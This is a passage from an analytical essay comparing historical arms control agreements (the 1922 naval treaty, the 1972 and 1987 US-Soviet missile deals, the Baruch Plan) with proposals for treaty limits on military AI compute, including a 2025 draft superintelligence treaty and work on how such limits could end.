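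- unequal disarmament: 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.4%
- equal limits: 0.6 × 3% + 0.4 × 10% = 5.8%

The unequal demand would be the safer choice only if it succeeded more than about 53% of the time. It might do so against a weak state, but almost certainly not against China, so even a government concerned only with avoiding catastrophe would have reason to offer China fairer terms.

Either side's systems could cause an accident, so a fear of accidents supports limits on both. It supports a one-sided ban only if the rival's systems are much more dangerous, perhaps because the rival is preparing an attack or ignores basic precautions. Such claims about a particular government need evidence.

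In some emergencies, one state's system may pose an immediate danger that leaves no time to negotiate equal terms. It then seems right to demand that the state shut the system down at once, even if others keep theirs running. But the halt is justified only while the emergency lasts. Afterwards, the demanding side would have to lift it or replace it with common rules, and could not use it to keep the rival permanently disarmed.

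Any government can claim an emergency, including one that only wants to stay ahead. American officials might sincerely believe that a Chinese training run threatened the world while Chinese officials believed the same of an American one. Outside investigators with access to both sites could help determine whether either belief was correct, and a state that refused to let them examine its own systems would weaken its case for shutting down its rival's.

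## How rivals of unequal strength agree on a ceiling

Rivals rarely start negotiating with equal forces. The stronger side wants to keep its lead, and the weaker side wants to keep its chance of catching up. They can still agree on a ceiling if continuing the race would leave both worse off. The main naval powers reached such an agreement in 1922, as did the United States and the Soviet Union in 1972 and 1987.

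| Choice | Naval treaty, 1922 | Missile agreement, 1972 | Missile treaty, 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the parties counted | Tons of battleships, battlecruisers and aircraft carriers | Launchers for long-range missiles | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km |
| Equal or unequal limits | Unequal | Unequal | Equal, at zero |
| Freeze or reduction | Scrapping, then a long pause in building | Freeze | Destruction of every missile covered |
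| Why the side with the worse numbers accepted | Its rivals could not fortify nearby islands | It led in bombers and warheads | Its rival removed missiles that could strike it within minutes |
| What stayed without a total limit | Cruisers, destroyers and submarines | Bombers and warheads | Missiles on ships and aircraft |

### Counting battleships by the ton

After the First World War the United States and Japan continued their large wartime naval programmes, and Britain had to try to match them. The race strained all three budgets. On 12 November 1921 the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing a ten-year halt to building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The powers would scrap their unfinished ships and many older ones. The United States, Britain and Japan would then keep capital ships in the ratio 10:10:6.

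The treaty text, in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), converted this ratio into tonnage limits and extended them to France and Italy.

| Country | Capital ships kept at first (tons) | Ceiling for capital ships after replacement | Ceiling for aircraft carriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 500,650 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 580,450 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
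| Japan | 301,320 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | about 217,700 | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | about 179,900 | 175,000 | 60,000 |

No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun wider than 16 inches, so a navy could not use its tonnage allowance on a few very large ships. The parties also agreed to measure tonnage by "standard displacement", the weight of a ship ready for sea with its crew and ammunition but without fuel. If they had included fuel, a navy that had to cross the Pacific would have used part of its allowance on oil.

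The choice of what to count also affected how far Japan seemed to be behind the United States. According to 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021), the Japanese delegation first put the existing strengths of Britain, the United States and Japan at 147:100:70.5. Hughes included unfinished ships in proportion to the work already done on them. In a telegram, the US State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, he wrote that this put the ratio of American to Japanese strength nearer 10:5 than 10:6. Japan therefore had about 70% of American strength by its own count and not much more than 50% by Hughes's.

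Britain had the largest fleet at sea but accepted equality with the United States because it might have fallen to third place if the arms race had continued. The treaty also set no limit on total cruiser tonnage, which suited Britain because it wanted many cruisers to protect its trade routes.

### Why Japan accepted 60%

No ratio could satisfy both the Japanese and American navies. Japanese planners calculated that they needed at least 70% of American strength to win a war in the western Pacific. American planners broadly agreed, so they wanted Japan to have only 60%.

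Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister and head of the Japanese delegation, overruled the officers who objected. He wanted good relations with the United States and knew Japan could hardly afford the race. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* adds that the prime minister, Takahashi Korekiyo, hoped to spend the savings on infrastructure and education.

Katō also needed something to show the Japanese public. Pell, in *Memorandum of Conversation*, a State Department record from 1936, quotes the minutes of a meeting on 2 December 1921 at which Katō sought help from Hughes and the British delegate. If he accepted the 60% ratio, he asked, "by what arguments could he justify it to his own people?" He suggested that the United States stop fortifying Guam, the Philippines and Hawaii, and offered to leave several Japanese islands unfortified in return. Warren reported from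 Tokyo, in *The Ambassador in Japan (Warren) to the Secretary of State*, that the foreign minister would yield on the ratio as part of a wider Pacific agreement covering fortifications.

The final treaty froze bases and fortifications on most of the three powers' Pacific islands but exempted Hawaii. The larger American fleet would have struggled to fight near Japan without a strong base there. The concession mattered much more to Japan than to the United States, since Hughes expected Congress to refuse to pay for bases in Guam and the Philippines anyway.

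Japan also saved the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that Hughes had wanted to scrap as unfinished. In return the United States completed two more battleships and Britain built two, so the ceilings rose while the ratio stayed the same.

Hughes also benefited from American codebreakers, who had been reading Japanese diplomatic messages and, according to the US Army's *Military Intelligence*, knew the lowest ratio that Tokyo would accept. This probably made it easier for him to hold out for 60%, though he had settled on his plan before the conference. But codebreaking could not have produced a deal if Japan's real minimum had been 70%.

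### The race moves to cruisers

The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but it did not limit how many cruisers a navy could build. *Treaty Cruiser* describes how the maximum size quickly became the standard and a race in cruisers replaced the race in battleships.

A conference in Geneva failed to stop this race in 1927, but another in London in 1930 stopped it for a few years. Naval Gazing (2019), a naval history site, lists the limits for heavy cruisers as 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan. Japan could have two-thirds as many heavy cruisers as the United States but only about 60% of the tonnage, because some of its ships were smaller. During the negotiations, Japan's naval chief of staff had objected that 60% in heavy cruisers was too little. According to a US State Department telegram, he called an overall ratio of 70% the minimum compatible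 with national security.

In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. Its ambassador explained in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that Tokyo wanted "discontinuance of the ratio system". The treaty expired at the end of 1936, and Japan secretly built the *Yamato* class, the most powerful battleships in the world.

The ceiling on battleships had held for more than a decade without inspectors. The system ended because Japan's navy had come to prefer a race, not because cheating went unnoticed. Takahashi, by then finance minister, still opposed higher military spending, and rebel soldiers murdered him in February 1936. Japan had also broken the wider settlement by seizing Manchuria in 1931. At the 1936 meeting that Pell recorded, the American diplomat Norman Davis complained that his country had given up superiority in the Pacific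 for a promise of political stability that Japan had not kept.

### What satellites could count in 1972

In May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each side two sites with 100 interceptors apiece for shooting down incoming missiles. A five-year agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. The United States could keep 1,054 on land and the Soviet Union 1,618. At sea the limits were 710 and 950, but each side could reach its limit only by retiring older launchers, so the United States could have at most 1,710 launchers in total and the Soviet Union 2,358.

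The two governments did not include inspections, so they limited things that satellites could photograph. A missile silo takes months to dig and can't be moved afterwards, and a submarine spends a long time in an open shipyard. A missile in a warehouse is much harder to find, so the governments counted launchers instead of missiles. Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide what they were meant to photograph. In *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, Egel and Vaynman (2021) write that satellites let the superpowers do without inspectors in some agreements of this period. Coe and Vaynman find that most Cold War agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself, because inspections would have exposed too much.

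A closed silo looks the same from above whether its missile carries one warhead or ten. The 1972 agreement limited launchers but not warheads, and both sides added warheads without breaking it. The American Minuteman III carried three, so 550 silos could hold 1,650 warheads. The Soviet Union later fitted up to ten on each of its 308 heaviest missiles, for a maximum of 3,080.

The United States accepted fewer launchers partly because it had about three times as many long-range bombers as the Soviet Union and roughly twice as many warheads. It had also stopped adding launchers in 1967, while the Soviet Union was still building them quickly, so a freeze stopped only the Soviet programme. Moscow got a limit on missile defences, in which American technology was ahead.

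These reasons did not satisfy everyone in Washington. Congress approved the agreement but, at Senator Henry Jackson's urging, asked that a future treaty not leave the United States with lower limits than the Soviet Union. In 1974 the two governments agreed on a framework that limited each side to 2,400 missile launchers and bombers. Like Katō, American leaders had found that unequal numbers were hard to defend at home, even when other advantages made up for them. An agreement is easier to defend if people can support it for different reasons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* argues that the missile-defence treaty served supporters of disarmament, of stability and of American advantage.

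### How an unacceptable zero became a treaty

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. NATO decided in December 1979 to station 572 American missiles there from 1983, while offering to negotiate. In November 1981 Ronald Reagan proposed to cancel the American missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped all its SS-20s and similar older missiles. Many people, including Reagan's secretary of state, Alexander Haig, thought Moscow could never accept, because it would have to give up hundreds of working missiles in exchange for the cancellation of missiles that were only planned.

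In July 1982 the American negotiator Paul Nitze and his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, tried a ceiling instead. On a walk in the woods near Geneva, they worked out a limit of 75 launchers for each side in Europe. Each American launcher would carry four cruise missiles with one warhead each, and each Soviet launcher would carry one missile with three warheads. The equal limit on launchers would have allowed 300 American warheads and 225 Soviet ones. The United States would also have given up its Pershing II, a fast ballistic missile. Neither government accepted the plan.

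The American missiles began to arrive in November 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out. When talks resumed in 1985, the United States had deployed missiles to trade. The Pershing II could hit targets in the western Soviet Union in about ten minutes, so Moscow had good reason to want it gone. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power that March, also wanted to spend less on the military and improve relations with the West. In October 1986 he and Reagan came close to agreeing on a limit of 100 warheads each, none of them in Europe. In July 1987 Gorbachev accepted a limit of zero worldwide, and they signed the treaty in December.

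By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, which left both sides with the same number. Inspectors checked the declared stocks, watched the destruction and could make short-notice visits for 13 years. Each side also kept inspectors at the gates of one factory in the other's country. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, still made the SS-25, a permitted missile that looked like the banned SS-20. Egel and Vaynman think Moscow accepted such intrusive inspections partly because its leaders had changed their minds in the mid-1980s about how much secrecy they needed.

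People who favour pressure credit the American deployment for this result, while others credit Gorbachev. Both probably mattered. Without the deployment, the United States would have had little to trade, but the Soviets first responded to it by walking out of the talks, and they accepted zero only after Gorbachev took power. Reagan's zero also applied to the United States and left each side with thousands of other nuclear warheads, so the treaty is weak support for demanding that a rival disarm completely.

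### What the Uppsala study counted

Three famous treaties are a small and favourable sample. The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden released a larger one, a database of arms control agreements, in June 2024 and extended it a year later, according to its *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues used the database to sort 128 agreements by how compliance was checked. In the strictest group, outsiders had access and could confirm what a state reported. In others, states only reported on themselves or only promised to consult. The largest group, nearly 40% of the agreements, had no oversight.

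States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. Wan and colleagues conclude that such agreements need trust between states that are also highly vulnerable to each other. This may be right, but their counts do not measure trust or vulnerability. One would also expect some drop in the 2000s, because the main treaties of the 1990s were still in force.

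The study has other limits. It is a short article from a two-day research event in April 2026. The agreements it covers date from 1817 to 2021, despite its title. It gives each agreement equal weight, whether the agreement covered one border or the largest nuclear arsenals. The data include only deals that states made, so they cannot show why other negotiations failed. The article also does not examine ratios or compensation. Its result is useful mainly as a warning that verified agreements are not the norm.

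Two companion articles from the same event are more relevant to unequal rivals. The first, *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026), scored the verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100. The 1987 missile treaty got 53.74, behind two later treaties between Washington and Moscow, START I (58.69) and New START (56.84). The article attributes these high scores to political symmetry, meaning both sides had the same reason and ability to demand strict checks. But the 2015 Iran agreement came fourth with 48.82, and nearly all its inspections applied to Iran. A weaker state may therefore accept close inspection in return for something else it wants, which for Iran was sanctions relief. The exact scores depend on how the article weights each feature of an agreement, such as inspectors' depth of access.

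In *Signed but Not Sealed*, Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues (2026) asked why some states sign agreements but never ratify them. They found no statistically significant link between failure to ratify and the number of verification mechanisms, the presence of dispute procedures or whether an agreement had two parties or many. They suspect that domestic politics is the reason, but their data did not measure it. Katō and Nixon both had difficulty defending unequal numbers at home, which is consistent with this explanation.

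### A bargaining range for compute

The same comparison between a deal and a race can be applied to military AI. Suppose that a stronger state holds 10 units of compute and a weaker one holds 4. Both expect to hold 20 and 12 if they race, and each considers the cost of racing as bad as losing 5 percentage points of its share of the total. The stronger state's share after a race would be 20 ÷ 32, or 62.5%. The limits of an acceptable deal are then

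**lowest share the stronger accepts = 62.5% − 5 = 57.5%**

**highest share the weaker lets it have = 62.5% + 5 = 67.5%**

Both states prefer any split between these figures, as in Fearon's $100 example. The range is 10 points wide, equal to their combined losses.

Ceilings of 10 and 6 would give the stronger state 62.5%, the same share as a race but without the expense. This is also the Washington ratio between the United States and Japan. The weaker state would build two more units and the stronger none. If the stronger state stayed at 10, the weaker could have any ceiling from about 4.8 to 7.4. Alternatively, the weaker state could stay at 4 if the stronger reduced its compute to between 5.4 and 8.3.

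Equal ceilings, a freeze at today's levels and total disarmament of the weaker state all fall outside the range. The table shows how much would have to change to bring each inside. Any one of the three changes is enough.

| Offer | Stronger state's share | Who refuses | Change in what both expect from a race | Change in the cost of racing | Side payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ceilings | 50% | The stronger | The weaker would reach at least 16.4 units instead of 12 | At least 12.5 points for the stronger | The weaker gives the stronger something worth 7.5 points |
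| Freeze at 10 and 4 | 71.4% | The weaker | The weaker would reach at most 10.1 units | At least 8.9 points for the weaker | The stronger gives the weaker 3.9 points |
| The weaker disarms | 100% | The weaker | The weaker would reach at most about 1 unit | At least 37.5 points for the weaker | The stronger gives the weaker 32.5 points |

A freeze comes closest to being acceptable. The weaker state would do better to freeze than to race if export controls slowed its chip supply enough. The stronger state could instead offer something worth about 4 points, such as access to civilian models. Timing also matters, because a state that expects its own chip factories to improve soon will want to wait, while its rival will want to sign now.

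Equality becomes possible if the weaker state is catching up quickly or if the stronger state comes to see the race as very dangerous. A series of serious AI accidents might persuade the stronger state that it would lose 12.5 points by racing, rather than 5. Its estimate has to rise because it is the one refusing equality. If only the weaker state came to fear accidents, it would just accept worse terms.

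Disarmament requires much larger changes. For the weaker state to accept without a payment, it would have to lose 37.5 points by racing, which is its whole expected share. A payment could work in principle, because the stronger state would gain 42.5 points over the least it would accept and could give up 32.5 of them. But once the weaker state had disarmed, it could not force the stronger state to keep paying. The calculation also treats every unit as equally valuable, although a state would surely value its last means of defence more than an addition to a large force. Payments are more plausible for a freeze or for equal ceilings, because each side would keep enough to respond if the other stopped paying.

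### When each side expects to win

The range depends on the two states sharing a forecast. Suppose the stronger expects a race to end at 20 and 8, which would give it 71.4% of the combined total, while the weaker expects 20 and 16, which would give the stronger only 55.6%. The stronger will not accept less than 66.4%, and the weaker will not let it have more than 60.6%. No split satisfies both, because their forecasts of the stronger's share differ by almost 16 points and they would lose only 10 points between them by racing.

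The two states need a concession that helps the receiver more than it hurts the giver, as the freeze on Pacific bases did. An ordinary payment would not help, since one side would lose whatever the other gained. Suppose the stronger state gets 67.5% of the compute but makes a promise that is as bad for it as losing 1 percentage point and as good for the weaker state as gaining 7. The stronger state then has the equivalent of 66.5%, just above its minimum, and the weaker has the equivalent of 32.5 + 7 = 39.5%, just above its minimum of 39.4%.

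For military AI, the stronger state might promise not to station autonomous weapons near its rival's coast. The rival could watch for violations, and the stronger state would lose little if it had no firm plans to put weapons there. A promise to keep AI-run cyber operations away from the rival's nuclear command networks might be worth even more, but would be harder to check. Egel and Vaynman similarly urge American negotiators to consider trading different kinds of concessions, including limits on missile defence, instead of insisting on equal numbers of the same weapon.

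### Choosing the unit for AI

The states also have to agree on how to measure compute. Suppose the stronger has 100,000 fast chips and the weaker has 80,000 that are half as fast. The stronger then has 71.4% of their combined computing power but only 55.6% of their chips. If they froze the number of chips, the weaker could legally double its computing power by replacing its old chips with fast ones. The stronger would therefore want to limit operations per second, measured by an agreed test that served the same purpose as standard displacement did for warships.

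A limit on the size of each training run resembles the naval powers' limit on the size of each cruiser. If no run could exceed 10²⁶ operations, both states might carry out many runs just below that figure. A limit only on total computing power would let a state use all of it for one enormous run. The naval powers limited both the size of each battleship and the total tonnage. States could likewise limit both the size of each run and total computing power, but inspectors would then have to check how operators used their chips as well as how many they had.

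An advantage that the ceiling doesn't count can also make a deal easier. Suppose that better software lets the stronger state get twice as much from each chip. Its 10 units come from 50,000 chips, while the weaker state's 4 units come from 40,000 chips of the same kind. Equal ceilings of 50,000 chips would give them 10 and 5 units. The stronger state's share would be 66.7%, within the original range, and the weaker state's leaders could tell their public that they had won equality.

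Such a deal would be fragile, because the weaker state might develop or steal equally good software. With equal numbers of chips, the stronger state's share of power would then fall to 50%. After 1972, American critics similarly worried that the Soviet Union's larger missiles and greater number of launchers could become a real advantage once it learned to put several warheads on a missile.

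## Cheating, outsiders and the end of an agreement

A ceiling that both rivals accept can still fail later. One of them may cheat, a third state may race ahead, better software may make the agreed number meaningless, or a new government may want to leave. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains a full draft of a treaty to be led by the United States and China, with terms for each of these events. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who want to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe, wrote it in 2025. The treaty would let armed forces keep using the models they already have, so it would restrict future military AI much more than present systems.

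### Thresholds and chips

The table lists the draft's main limits and what stands behind each of them.

| Subject | Rule | What backs it |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | No run above 10²⁴ operations | Sanctions, then force |
| Medium-sized runs | Above 10²² operations, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run | Orders to pause the run, then sanctions or force |
| Further training of older models | No run above 10²³ operations | Sanctions, then force |
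| Existing chips | States move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to a declared site within 120 days | Inspections, sanctions, then force |
| Outsiders | Members refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines that make them | Trade restrictions, then force |
| Leaving | A state gives 12 months' notice and surrenders or disables its clusters | Force |

The limit of 10²⁴ is low. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about three times as much computation, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit. The drafters chose a cautious figure because nobody can predict how large a training run would produce a dangerous model. The limit for further training is lower still, because the weights of many older models are public and nobody can recall them.

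Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They could perform 10²² operations in about a week but would take two years to reach 10²⁴. The treaty would therefore not restrict hobbyists, but an army could also spend a week adapting an existing model on 16 chips without telling anyone.

Owners would keep their chips, and the largest data centres would stay where they are. Smaller clusters would move to shared sites that inspectors could watch. Each state would update its register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction.

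The 120-day deadline looks optimistic by the drafters' own estimates. They expect authorities to register clusters of 10,000 chips on the first day and clusters of 100 by about day 100, but not clusters of 16 until the second year. They also estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. An honest government could therefore miss the deadline, and its rival would have trouble telling the delay from cheating.

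### Who moves first

Each side also has to decide how much to give up before it has seen the other do the same. Much can depend on this, as it did in 1946, when Bernard Baruch and Andrei Gromyko disagreed over whether control or disarmament should come first. *The Baruch Plan* (Atomic Archive, 1946), Baruch's speech, called for an atomic authority that would survey the world's uranium as one of its earliest tasks and run all the dangerous plants. The United States would keep its bombs until both the controls and the punishments for violations were working.

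Gromyko wanted states to destroy their atomic weapons within three months and pass laws against violations within six, according to a June 1946 press report, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* (National Library of New Zealand). In August, he called the importance of inspection "greatly exaggerated" and left any sanctions to the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto (*Atomic Energy Control*, Papers Past). Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, called the Soviet proposal disingenuous and thought it was meant to draw attention away from inspection (*The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, 1946).

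The order of inspection and disarmament matters most if an agreement collapses halfway, and the United States and the Soviet Union each proposed the order in which an early collapse would hurt the other. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would still have had its bombs and would also have learned where the Soviet Union's uranium was. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have had no bombs and no reliable way to tell whether Soviet scientists were building some.

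A better order might not have saved the talks. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, shows that Moscow later moved towards the American position. In October 1946 its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, attacked Baruch's plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly, but in November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection. In December the UN's atomic energy commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because Moscow could veto it in the Security Council. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.

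When both sides want an agreement, they can reduce the danger by taking small steps in turn. Suppose each side loses 6 by making its full concession and gains 10 from the other's, so both end up 4 ahead if they finish. If one side makes its whole concession at once, the other can do nothing in return, and the first side loses 6. If they divide the exchange into ten equal steps, the side that moves first risks only 0.6 at a time. A partner that stopped after receiving one step would avoid losing 0.6 but give up a gain of 0.4 on each of the nine remaining steps, or 3.6 in total.

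This reasoning fails at the last step, when the partner has received everything and gains nothing by completing its own part. The side that moves first may expect this and refuse to take that step. The step before it then becomes the last, and the same doubt can affect every earlier step back to the first. Both sides therefore need some benefit that continues after the exchange and would be lost by cheating. Baruch offered peaceful uses of atomic energy, and an AI agreement could offer a continuing supply of chips.

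In the 2025 draft, the ban on large training runs takes effect immediately, but states have 120 days to register their chips. Putting the ban before registration is closer to Gromyko's order than to Baruch's, although intelligence agencies probably already know where the largest data centres are. The drafters also describe a slower path. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration and a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Later they would exchange confidential annual reports and announce large training runs in advance. They would negotiate limits only after these steps.

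### Responding to a suspected breach

The draft offers members several responses, which differ greatly in speed and severity.

| Response | Speed | Severity | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to pause a declared training run | Immediate | Low | The United States or China |
| Request for an explanation | 36 hours to acknowledge, five days to answer | Low | Nobody |
| Inspection of a suspected site | Access within 24 hours of approval | Moderate, since inspectors may learn secrets | The United States or China |
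| Extra monitoring, surrender of chips or a call for sanctions | No deadline | Moderate to high | The United States or China |
| Sabotage, seizure or military attack | Immediate in an emergency | Very high | Nobody beforehand |

The governing council starts with only two members, the United States and China, and can act only when both agree. Either country could therefore block an inspection of a site on its own territory or a finding that it had broken the treaty. Baruch had insisted on avoiding this: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements." Refusing an inspection would look suspicious but would not prove guilt, because a state may simply be protecting its secrets, as Iraq was in the 1990s.

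The draft also permits force, which it calls "protective action". Any member could use it on credible evidence, normally as a last resort. That member would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop, and it could not seize territory or replace a government. The other members promise not to retaliate. The draft also assumes that anyone who trains a model above the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. So a company that used twice the permitted computation on a translation model could in principle expose its country to attack, although the attack would have to be necessary and proportionate.

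A nuclear-armed government is unlikely to keep a promise not to retaliate after missiles destroy one of its data centres. The proposed legal basis, self-defence, is also doubtful because a training run isn't an armed attack.

If a state is accused of undeclared work, the draft provides no quick, mild response that the state cannot veto. The drafters mention two devices that might partly fill this gap. Each country could install switches that let the other shut down its clusters, or new chips could stop working unless several governments kept renewing their licences. Shutting down computing power for a week would do far less harm than a missile strike. But either government might use the switch in an unrelated crisis, and it would not shut down hidden chips.

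### When detection comes too late

Baruch thought a state that seized one of the authority's plants might need 12 months to build a bomb, or less if it had prepared secretly. Other governments would have had some time to debate a response. By the 2025 draft's figures, 10,000 H100s could pass the limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 28 hours, before the accused state had to acknowledge a request for an explanation.

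Passing the limit doesn't make a model dangerous, so larger runs are a fairer test of the procedure. Suppose monitors have a 2% chance each day of noticing a hidden site with 10,000 H100s, and then need six more days to demand an explanation and inspect the site.

| Size of the run | Training time | Chance of noticing it in time | Chance of noticing and inspecting it in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 1.2 days | 2% | 0% |
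| 10²⁵ operations | 12 days | 21% | 11% |
| 10²⁶ operations | 117 days | 91% | 89% |

The procedure would therefore be adequate against a very large run at a small hidden site, but would usually fail against a run a tenth as large. It would do worse if the accused state vetoed the inspection.

Destroying the data centre after training ends may achieve little, because the model may already have been copied elsewhere. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second could copy in about 13 minutes. The model would also fit into the memory of 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the draft allows outside monitored sites. Inspectors who seized every chip a week later might still not know how many copies existed.

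Late detection still has some value. Other states could prevent the next training run and seize some of the chips that the cheater would need to run thousands of copies of the model at once. But this would not undo the breach the way destroying illegal missiles would. The drafters add that an agreement would then have to control how people run models as well as how they train them.

### States that stay outside

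The drafters estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, the next developer might catch up within a couple of years. A treaty between the United States and China would therefore provide time, but not permanent safety.

To persuade other states to join, the drafters mainly offer access to AI chips. Members could buy chips and keep using them under supervision, while outsiders could buy neither chips nor the equipment to make them. Outsiders might still rent monitored chips in member countries. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status makes membership awkward. The drafters suggest it could accept inspections without formally joining, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

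Refusing sales would work slowly against a state that already had chips. An outsider with 5,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in about 23 days, long before sanctions did much harm. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would let members use force against outsiders as well as against one another. But an outsider has not promised to tolerate an attack, and the threat would be far less credible against a nuclear power such as Russia than against a small country.

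The terms of membership may also deter some states from joining. The United States and China alone would control the budget, approve inspections and amend the treaty unless they admitted others to the council. Countries that already resent the privileges of the nuclear powers would probably object to a second arrangement of this kind.

### Lowering the threshold as algorithms improve

The drafters cite an estimate that the computation needed to train an equally capable model falls by a factor of three each year. To keep the same capability out of reach, the limit would have to fall equally fast:

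**limit after t years = 10²⁴ ÷ 3ᵗ**

After two years the limit would be about 1.1 × 10²³ operations. After a little over four years it would be 10²², which 16 H100s can perform in a week. The largest cluster allowed to go unmonitored would also have to shrink, from 16 chips to less than a tenth of one chip after five years, so inspectors would have to monitor home computers. Progress can also be abrupt. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, alone reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2.

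For this reason the drafters want states to restrict research on more efficient training and better AI chips. If the restrictions slowed annual improvement from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.3, the limit would fall to 10²² in about 17 years instead of four. The drafters concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers might escape notice.

The head of the treaty's technical body could change a threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it by consensus, so either Washington or Beijing could restore the old threshold with a veto. The drafters see the consensus requirement as protection against pressure to weaken the limits, and it does protect against raising the threshold. But an unchanged threshold also becomes less restrictive every year as algorithms improve, so a government that wanted looser limits could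 get them by vetoing every reduction.

A schedule could reverse this by cutting the limit by a fixed proportion each year unless both governments agreed to keep it, so that a veto would preserve the cut. The proportion might be wrong, so the technical body would still have to test new models and report what developers could do with a given amount of computation. Baruch had a similar plan for the line between safe and dangerous atomic work, which he expected to move with new discoveries. He wanted the authority to lead the world in atomic research, since otherwise it would not know where to draw the line.

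### How a limit could end

Most proposals for limiting AI describe the restrictions in detail but contain little about how they would end. Finke (2026) tries to correct this in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. He considers a case in which the NATO countries and China have signed an agreement to limit training computation, while a few weaker states remain outside it. The parties could raise the limit in stages or end it altogether.

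He first surveyed earlier agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, missile defence, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None of them sets conditions for ending the whole agreement once it has achieved its purpose. They mainly regulate how a dissatisfied state can leave. The notice period ranges from three months in the Biological Weapons Convention to two years in the Washington naval treaty. States have also disputed whether a departure was justified. Many members of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, for example, still don't recognise North Korea's withdrawal.

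Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria. Accuracy means the condition reflects whether the danger has fallen, even when companies or governments try to manipulate it. Verifiability means the parties can agree on whether it holds. Preservation of sovereignty means a state keeps a realistic way out if its view of the risks changes. Precedent means similar conditions have worked before. He gives accuracy the most weight and precedent the least, because he assumes the governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

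| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed term | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety, for example as judged by experts | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
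| A condition that the parties agree on later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

These ratings are one researcher's judgement, and some are debatable. For example, Finke gives the absence of incidents a medium score for accuracy but calls it only weak evidence that larger models would be safe. A state that wanted to keep the limit could also stage an incident.

Approval by experts scores best for accuracy, but the parties would have to decide what to ask them. If a council of experts estimated the chance of catastrophe over the next 25 years, a government that worried more about unemployment or less about rogue AI might reject the answer. The parties could instead set narrower tests, such as whether anyone can make a model produce dangerous instructions. One company's testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking a model's safeguards without fully defeating them. When the company opened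 a similar challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If a treaty had relied on the private test, its members would have relaxed the limit too soon.

Because the right test is still unknown, Finke recommends postponing the choice. The limit would apply for five years while a new organisation proposed conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit for two years or let it end. He took the idea from the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, whose members first committed to research and agreed on binding limits two years later. Under his plan, however, AI developers would be under a limit during the research. A weakness is that a government impatient to resume training could reject every proposed condition and then refuse the extension.

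### Would four months' notice be enough?

Finke would also let a state leave with four months' notice after extraordinary events, such as an outsider obtaining enough chips to train a model at the treaty's limit and starting to build a data centre. A member should be able to leave in time to stay ahead of the outsider. Finke chose four months because that was about the fastest time in which a frontier data centre had been built, according to April 2026 data from the research group Epoch AI. The fastest plan for a gigawatt site allowed 12 months. About 72% of the 86 agreements in a study he cites have notice periods longer than four months.

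The member stays ahead only if

**time to notice + notice period + member's training time < building time + outsider's training time**

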